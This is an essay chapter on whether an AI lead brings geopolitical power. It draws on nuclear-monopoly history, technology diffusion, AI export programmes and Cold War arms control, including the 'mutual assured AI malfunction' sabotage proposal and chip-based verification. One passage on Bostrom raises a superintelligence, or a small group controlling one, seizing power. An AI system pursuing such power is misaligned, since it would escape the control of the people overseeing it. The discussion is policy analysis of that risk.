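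### Would an AI monopoly be different?

A country with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it much more flexibly than Truman could use the bomb. Nobody believed that he would destroy Moscow over the government of Bulgaria, so threatening a nuclear attack was useless in most disputes. A government could use AI every day to find military secrets, develop products or create medicines to offer countries that could not get them elsewhere. It could also use AI to damage a rival in ways too small to justify a nuclear response.

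A state leading in AI could expand its use of the technology faster than the United States could build atomic bombs. In the first two years after Hiroshima, slow production of plutonium and uranium limited the US stockpile to 13 weapons. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its existing chips allow. The leading state might also conceal its advantage, whereas the bomb was public knowledge by 7 August 1945.

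Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might be less restrained than the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. The American government had to deal with divided officials, uncertain estimates and voters who wanted their soldiers home. A system without these limits, or a small group that controlled one, might be more willing to seize power. Much would therefore depend on who controlled the AI, and a democracy's restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence that a dictator would also show restraint.

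In other respects an AI monopoly would be weaker than the American nuclear monopoly was. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China and Russia have them now. American nuclear scientists were about four years ahead of Soviet ones, while American AI companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones. The nuclear monopoly shows that a state with a large technological lead can fail to make other states obey, but it is not evidence of what would happen if the leader's technology were useful in almost every dispute.

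### Spreading a technology through an economy

A country might also gain power more slowly, by becoming much richer than its rivals. Suppose two economies start equal and AI raises one's growth to 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. After ten years the first would be about ten times as large. It could then outspend its rival on conventional forces, foreign aid and research, though it still could not safely invade if the rival had nuclear weapons. This would require the leader to use AI throughout its economy while its rival failed to do the same for a decade.

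Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing raise national output only when thousands of ordinary businesses adopt them. That requires common standards, and it depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on brilliant inventors. Ding thinks this is not accounted for in the common theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting most of their profits.

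His late nineteenth-century example is machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. If new industries were decisive, Germany should have pulled ahead, because its chemists led the world and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. Instead, the United States became the leading economic power without leading in science. Britain had pioneered many machine tools, but American manufacturers adopted them most widely, first to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. New technical colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and a standard screw thread let different factories use the same parts. By the early twentieth century, American industry had roughly twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry.

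Ding has also used the Soviet Union, with its backward factories, as an example of the opposite pattern. Observers who judged the country by Sputnik overestimated its long-term strength, and in 2023 he argued that people were making a similar mistake about China. Newer evidence is mixed. Chinese factories installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined, and the government's plans for AI focus on practical use. If Ding's theory is right, those plans may matter more than a lead of several months in the best model.

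Ding's theory has limits as a guide to AI. It rests on a few industrial revolutions, each of which had many other causes, and it describes changes that took decades. It also explains economic power better than it explains a sudden military advantage, because a cyber weapon can do damage without first spreading through thousands of businesses.

### How fast can AI spread?

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate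 for Anthropic mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, so it is compatible with much slower change in the wider economy.

AI may nevertheless spread faster than earlier technologies, because people can use it on computers and phones they already own. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of working-age Americans were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20 per cent at a similar stage. But in 2024 workers were still using generative AI in only a few per cent of all working hours.

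Aschenbrenner expected that gap to close suddenly. Businesses now have to redesign their work around AI tools, but a more capable AI could join a company much as a remote employee does, by reading its documents and using its software. It might do much of the reorganising itself. Someone would still have to give it access, check its work and take responsibility for its mistakes. Hospitals and armies are likely to do this more slowly than software companies.

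If AI spreads quickly, a monopoly on it would also be harder to keep, because rivals learn from the products that companies sell. A government could try to preserve its lead by keeping the best AI secret, but then its own businesses could not use it.

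## Do the countries that lead in AI set the rules for the rest?

A state can influence how other countries run their affairs without defeating its rivals. Britain never governed Argentina, but in the nineteenth century British companies built most of its railways and London banks lent it much of the money it borrowed. A lead in AI could bring similar influence if other countries depend on the leader's products, follow its technical standards, absorb its political views from its models or fear losing access to its AI.

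### Depending on foreign chips and models

Few countries have a frontier model, and fewer can make advanced chips. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Even in Europe, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the cloud market.

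A government commits itself much more by choosing chips and a cloud provider than by choosing a chatbot. A company that uses an American model over the internet can often switch to another within days, but moving its data and software to a new cloud provider may take months or years. Switching a data centre from Nvidia chips to Huawei's would require new hardware and rewritten programs.

### Standards follow products

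In the 1980s most Western governments backed an official set of rules for connecting computers, called OSI, and the US government told its agencies to buy equipment that followed it. Engineers were already using a rival set, TCP/IP, which the Pentagon had paid for and which came with popular versions of the Unix operating system. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the standard, and the internet still runs on it.

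AI companies are setting standards in a similar way. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to other software. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all supported it within months, though no government had asked them to. But anyone can use an open standard, so inventing one gives a country less power than owning a product that others have to buy.

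A government with a large market can also set rules without leading in the technology. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port in 2023 because of a European law, and sold the new design worldwide. Experts surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* expected the European Union to be an important influence on AI governance. They also expected governments and markets to adopt competing safety and transparency standards, which would leave no single country setting the rules.

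### Political values in models

Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line, and the models still do so to some extent when foreigners use them. In 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. American politics affects models too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what the order called "ideological dogmas", such as diversity policies.

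Users can change an open model. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship and offered that version to customers. The internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, whom Jeffrey Ding quotes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubt that infrastructure exports political values at all. The internet did not liberate China, Russia and Iran, though Americans once expected it to, and Yoo and Mueller see no better reason to expect Chinese networks to make free countries repressive. Chatbots may influence opinion more than cables and routers do because they answer questions directly, but nobody has yet measured a lasting effect on a country's politics.

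### Cutting off access

On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. Germany then had to send many messages over routes that the British could tap. Companies can now cut off communications remotely. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned Nayara. The refiner lost access to its email and data. It sued in Delhi and got the services back about a week later.

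The American government has been extending its control over who gets AI hardware. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government's November 2026 chip rule also covers sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

Threats to cut off supplies can backfire. In the 1980s Washington restricted India's access to Cray supercomputers, so India set up a state computing centre that built its own machine by 1991. Rivals can also retaliate, as China did with rare earths. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* says the United States is softening its threats so that adversaries do not cripple important parts of its economy.

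### Anthropic's two futures

In May 2026 Anthropic published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", which argues that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone. The paper divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence, or which countries build the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption, or how well they use AI in their own businesses and public services.
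- Global distribution, or whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on.
- Resilience, or which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies.

It then describes two versions of 2028.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Loopholes stay open |
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
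| Markets abroad | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese data centres and models spread, above all in poorer countries |
| Rules and norms | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |
| Cyber conflict | The American lead deters attacks | Democracies have no advantage |

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front. But in its second scenario, China gains influence abroad because its models, though slightly worse than American ones, are cheaper and customers can run them on their own premises. If so, price and distribution could matter more to third countries than having the best model.

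Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in its recommendations, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and bring it customers through government help with exports. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) cited a report that Anthropic might take part in the American export programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports and cloud access.

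Ding's main objection is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved the date to 2028. Anthropic also says a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, whereas Ding found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through transport, communications and logistics. He argues that the case for chip controls is weaker if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes Ding's dismissal of short timelines less convincing than it was in May, but it does not address his point that organisations change slowly.

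Ding also rejects the choice between a world where the United States leads in AI and one where China does. He considers a purely American or purely Chinese set of AI products fanciful, because Perplexity, an American company, has let its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks stricter chip controls would make it harder to achieve the cooperation on safety that Anthropic wants.

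The paper has little to say about what other countries want. In both scenarios they are mainly markets for one side or the other.

### Empires of AI

In October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an article by the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral student Lisa Klaassen, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who invests in AI. They argue that the United States and China are building a new kind of empire that extends to knowledge. The Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu (2026) describes a centre that owns the models and a periphery that rents them. A government in the periphery may provide public services with a model it can't inspect, and a company there may build a product on a service whose owner could withdraw it or raise its price overnight. The periphery also supplies minerals from Congo and Indonesia, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines who label training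 data for a few dollars an hour.

According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the three also warn that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to an outside enemy. Huxiu's editors summarise the article as proposing a trilemma, in which a great power can manage any two of a technological lead, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare at home, but will struggle to keep all three. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 while introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, war debts and a new welfare state forced it to give up commitments abroad. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

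The economist Andrew Watt objects that this confuses money with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts, so the limit on its spending is the supply of workers, factories and electricity. Britain after 1945 urgently needed dollars, which it could not print, whereas the United States today borrows in its own currency. The Cold War also counts against the trilemma. The United States spent heavily on weapons, defended dozens of allies and created Medicare in 1965. This spending contributed to inflation, and the country gave up the dollar's link to gold in 1971, but it did not have to abandon any of the three. Private companies also pay for most American AI, which eases pressure on the federal budget as long as investors keep funding them.

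"Empire" is also a doubtful label. The three define an empire as a power that rules people without their explicit consent, yet most governments that use American or Chinese AI chose to buy it and could, with some difficulty, stop using it. The word fits better where a country has only one possible supplier.

### What Washington is selling

The American AI Exports Program began with an order from Trump in July 2025. It promotes packages that combine chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, so a foreign government can buy a complete system from one group of companies. An official at the U.S. Department of Commerce said the aim is for the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Chosen groups get priority when they apply for export licences, help from American diplomats and referrals for federal loans, according to the law firm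 Pillsbury.

Another law firm's memo, Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), points out that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. A buyer that wanted American chips with a Chinese model would have to buy them outside the programme.

By July the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). Officials worried they had too few staff for the work. In November the department chose 33 groups, including one with Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the programme's name had changed to match Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

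It is too early to count sales under the AI exports programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Rich customers such as the Gulf states can already buy what they like, subject to export licences. The programme would add more to American influence in countries that need loans, where China has been lending for years.

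The United States is also organising its suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an agreement to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI requires. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The United States expanded the project in June (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), and in August the State Department began a scheme to speed up trade in AI materials among allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Unlike CoCom, which kept technology from an enemy, Pax Silica mainly tries to maintain supplies between friendly countries. Its members benefit directly, which may make it easier to keep them together.

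### What Beijing offers

China's most visible offer is the many AI models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies let anyone download for free. A ministry in a poor country can run one on its own computers without sending data to China or paying a subscription, and nobody can take the model back. This spreads Chinese technology widely but gives Beijing little control over the people who use it. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, which would make users more dependent on them.

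Data centres and networks create stronger ties. AidData, an American research group, counted $1.34 trillion in Chinese loans and grants to developing countries between 2000 and 2021, though only a small part went to digital projects. Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, according to a widely quoted estimate. In its 2017 AI plan, China called for spreading AI through the Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. But China has few chips to offer other countries, because Huawei cannot make enough for customers at home. In Anthropic's second scenario, China has chips to export only because its own companies are using American ones.

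In July 2025, three days after the American *AI Action Plan* appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that have no seat in groups such as the G7. It would also give China a leading role in a body it designed, much as the United States had in the institutions of the 1940s. In March 2024, more than 120 countries co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations. That July, more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries, including many that had co-sponsored the American one.

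### Who uses whose AI?

Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with more than 60 per cent, while the United States had 28 per cent.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
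| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

People in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its share was small in North America and Europe. Outside Africa, it did best in places where American companies mostly do not offer their chatbots, so the figures partly reflect which chatbots are available rather than which ones people prefer. Microsoft sells American AI and has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese competition.

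A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, and American models for 16 per cent. Many users of the Chinese models were programmers in rich democracies. Anthropic says, however, that businesses adopt Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones. In late 2025, then, American companies led among paying customers, while Chinese companies were strong wherever cost, sanctions or the freedom to modify a model mattered most.

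### The contest for the newly independent states

Dozens of colonies became independent between 1945 and 1975, and both superpowers courted them with loans, weapons and engineers. Many of the new governments tried to avoid taking sides. In 1955, leaders of 29 Asian and African countries met in Bandung, Indonesia, and in 1961 a group including India, Egypt and Yugoslavia founded the Non-Aligned Movement.

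Non-alignment often meant taking help from both sides. In the 1950s India built three large steelworks, one with Soviet help, one with West German and one with British. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam. The Soviet Union helped Egypt build it instead, and the dam was finished by 1970. This help did not secure Egypt's lasting loyalty. Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972 and was a major recipient of American aid by the end of the decade.

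Suppliers had more power over countries that needed their goods every day, but not as much as they hoped. During droughts in the mid-1960s, India relied on American grain. President Lyndon Johnson released it about a month at a time, partly to push India into farm reforms and partly out of anger at its criticism of the Vietnam War. India made many of the reforms but kept criticising the war. It also resolved never to be so dependent again, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

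India and Egypt could bargain because they had two possible suppliers. Third countries today are in a similar position as long as Chinese AI is good enough to be a real alternative. Most of them would lose that alternative in Anthropic's first scenario, so a government can have good reason to want the American lead to stay small even if it dislikes the Chinese Communist Party.

Non-alignment was sometimes dangerous during the Cold War, because the superpowers backed coups and civil wars in countries whose loyalty they doubted, including the Congo and Angola. So far the contest over AI has involved licences, loans and prices, and a country that makes the wrong choice risks being cut off from chips rather than having its government overthrown.

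### Aligning, mixing and building

*The AI Divide* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes much the same choices for countries other than the United States and China. They can align with one side, deal with both or build their own systems, and none can count on stable access to foreign AI.

The United Arab Emirates has moved furthest towards the United States. Under American pressure, its main AI company, G42, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and in 2025 the US government backed a plan for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Malaysia found it harder to move towards China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, then withdrew the statement the next day.

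Countries mix American and Chinese models more often than they mix American and Chinese chips. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, but in November 2025 its national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Saudi Arabia buys Nvidia chips, and its state oil company has used DeepSeek's models.

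Almost no country can build everything at home. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and Christopher Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that sovereignty means being able to design, train and run advanced models, not just use them. France has Mistral, a company that makes good models, and two Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but both rely on Nvidia chips. A country can get much of the benefit more cheaply by keeping its data at home and running an open model that no supplier can switch off, though it would still need someone else's next model to keep up.

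### What the American-led order rested on

After 1945 the United States shaped the rules of trade, finance and security for much of the world. The timing suggests that its economic strength mattered more than its technology, so a lead in AI might not bring similar influence. Delegates from 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in July 1944, a year before the first atomic test. At the time, the United States made about half the world's manufactured goods and held most of its gold, and nearly every country needed to borrow from it or sell to it.

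The *Foreign Affairs* article on AI empires cites the historian Geir Lundestad's description of the American-led order as an "empire by invitation", because many governments wanted American protection. It also lists the dollar, American-led banks, military bases and the nuclear umbrella as foundations of that order. Of these, only the nuclear umbrella depended mainly on advanced technology. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and launched the first satellite, but it never built a comparable order, because it had less to lend and sell and kept its European allies partly by force.

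In 1956, financial pressure from the United States helped push Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons, to withdraw from Egypt. Britain had invaded with France and Israel to regain the Suez Canal. The pound came under pressure, and Washington blocked the emergency loans Britain needed. Britain accepted a ceasefire the day after its troops landed. Washington kept up the financial pressure, and about four weeks later Britain announced that it would withdraw.

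Japan's experience in the 1980s suggests that a technological lead alone does not let a country set the rules. By 1986, Japanese companies were selling more computer chips than American companies were. That September, the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that limited cheap Japanese chip exports and aimed to give foreign companies a larger share of Japan's market. Japan accepted the American rules because it depended on American customers and troops.

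Technology still mattered, because efficient factories had made the United States rich enough to finance other countries. AI could do the same for the country that uses it best. But other governments accepted American rules largely because they got access to American markets, loans and protection in return. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Japan, South Korea and India, three countries it wanted as partners in AI.

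## Can Cold War deterrence and arms control be applied to AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly through threats of retaliation and, from 1963, through agreements that each side could check. Some of those agreements are useful models for AI, especially the hotline and the limits on things that inspectors can count. The threats are harder to copy because a dangerous advance in AI, unlike a nuclear attack, might go unnoticed.

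### Why mutual assured destruction seemed stable

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two countries can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack. To do this, each needs a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive the attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, eventually thought the American force was sufficient if it could kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. By the end of the decade both countries had missile submarines that could hide at sea and fire back, so neither could expect to gain by striking first.

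New technology could upset this balance. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires them all destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Missile defences were also a danger, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

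MAD gave leaders a strong reason not to attack deliberately, but less protection against mistakes. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American computers show a mass Soviet attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. People caught both errors in time. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent about a system that is almost certain to fail eventually.

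### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts MAD to AI as "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, no country would try to dominate the others through superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Schmidt and Wang both profit from the AI industry, though the proposal would limit what that industry could build.

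The three expected sabotage to escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to spoil a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power and cooling systems of data centres, and finally bomb the centres themselves. They recommended building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argued that the United States and China were already in this position, whether or not they had said so.

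The threat works only if a government can see what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue plausibly that it can see a good deal, because frontier projects need enormous buildings and thousands of employees, some of whom leak information. But spies who know where a data centre is may not know what its models can do. Good security makes this harder to find out, because protecting a company's models from terrorists also hides them from the rival government. Hendrycks and his co-authors nevertheless call for both strong protection and enough visibility for deterrence.

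The attack must also do lasting damage. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within about a year. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear programme. In a 2025 reply to the MAIM proposal, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND questioned how closely MAIM resembled MAD and whether attackers could reliably stop a programme whose computing was spread over many sites. Supporters can answer that delay may be enough, since a country whose training runs keep failing gains little by racing. That argument is stronger if the competition is long than if the leader needs only a few more months to win.

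In a 2025 essay titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues cite them in arguing that a government would be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until there is evidence of it. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

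American policy towards China's first atomic bomb supports the doubters. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and Khrushchev showed no interest. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. At the time, unlike now, China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

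Finally, both sides must know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about AI that improves itself with little human help. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has already handed over some of its own. No government has publicly called this a red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence research, argued in 2025 that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence. An earlier and clearer line, such as a limit on the compute used for training, would leave more time to react, but it would also forbid a great deal of harmless work.

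Even with a clear line, errors would be more dangerous under MAIM than under MAD. A government that relies on MAD has reason to hold fire after an ambiguous warning, because its submarines could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. One that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so an ambiguous warning gives it a reason to strike.

Another proposal is closer to nuclear deterrence. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022, according to Hatz, that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two proposals conflict, because the better a country deters attacks on its data centres, the less its rivals' threats of sabotage can restrain it. Governments may well sabotage each other's AI projects, as they did nuclear ones, but relying on this to prevent a race would be unwise.

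### The hotline, the test ban and SALT

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators and leaders time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The hotline didn't require inspectors because neither side gave up any weapons.

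A ban on nuclear tests took much longer. Talks began in 1958 and stalled over underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always tell from earthquakes. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered no more than three. In July 1963 negotiators left underground tests out and finished in less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders. It reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

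The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also limited weapons that each side could see the other had. In May 1972 the two governments froze the number of missile launchers, allowing the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they had more bombers and more warheads per missile. A separate treaty restricted each country to two missile defence sites, which left both countries open to retaliation.

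The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and listening stations to check each other's compliance with arms control treaties. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them, and a joint commission discussed suspected violations. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. Routine on-site inspections began only under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

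The launcher limits did not cover warheads. During the 1970s the United States roughly doubled the number of warheads in its long-range forces while adding hardly any missiles, and the Soviet Union followed. As the example of the silos shows, extra warheads could make a first strike more tempting. Later treaties did limit warheads, but New START, the last of them between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

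### What could inspectors check in AI?

Advanced chips are the easiest things to check because so few factories make them. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips leaving the factory, but they would still have to find the millions of chips that companies have already bought, including smuggled ones.

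Large data centres are visible too. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 140 megawatts including cooling, which is more than the average combined demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the construction, the power lines and the waste heat. But 1,000 such chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building and draw little attention.

Inspectors would have to look inside a data centre to learn what its chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the records and require the company to produce a matching history of the training run. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding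 none of the 10,000. This assumes the list of chips is complete and nobody has altered the records. Companies would also want proof that the inspectors could not steal their models.

| What an agreement might limit | Closest Cold War method | How well it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | Inspectors at missile factories | Well for new chips, badly for smuggled or older ones |
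| Large data centres | Satellite photographs of silos | Well, except for small or scattered sites |
| Training runs | Inspections on the ground | Possibly, with reliable records inside the chips |
| Research methods and copies of models | None | Badly, since both are easy to hide |
| Military use of AI | None that could check software | Badly, except where behaviour reveals it |

Most of these methods fail for software, because finished models are easy to copy and modify. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz think the techniques are not mature enough to give proof that all experts would accept.

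Better methods would also weaken any limit on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, negotiators would have to cut a limit by seven-eighths within two years to keep the same models out of reach. Companies that could not add chips would put more effort into improving their methods, much as the superpowers added warheads when they could not add missiles. A limit would need frequent revision, but it might still be worth having because it would slow progress and make the largest projects visible.

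The two countries could also share safety techniques without agreeing to any limits. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China keep their nuclear weapons safe. Simple ideas were fairly easy to share, but more complex technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing how its own weapons worked. AI companies would similarly risk revealing how their best models work if they explained in detail how they test them.

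### Does a large lead help in negotiations?

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty as unrealistic and proposed that the United States offer China a deal once American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei had a similar idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use chip controls and rapid development to get ahead, share the benefits with countries that joined it, and eventually persuade its adversaries to stop competing.

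The United States tried to bargain from an even stronger position in June 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international agency would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that negotiators settle inspections later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

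Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025, according to Hatz, that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But the American monopoly was not the only cause of the plan's failure. Other scholars whom Hatz reviews blame growing hostility, secrecy, American domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have rejected even a more generous plan.

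SALT succeeded when the two arsenals were closer in size. In June 1967, when the United States still had far more long-range missiles, Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. A year later, when its own missile force was growing quickly, the Soviet Union agreed to talks. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed them until November 1969.

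Equal numbers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the United States had more than six times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1963, the year of the hotline and the test ban. But by then neither country could count on escaping terrible damage in a nuclear war. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

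The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best evidence for negotiating from strength. The Soviet Union already had medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe when the United States began deploying its own there in 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out but later returned, and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The American missiles gave Washington something to trade, though no hope of winning a nuclear war. Gorbachev's desire to end the confrontation also mattered.

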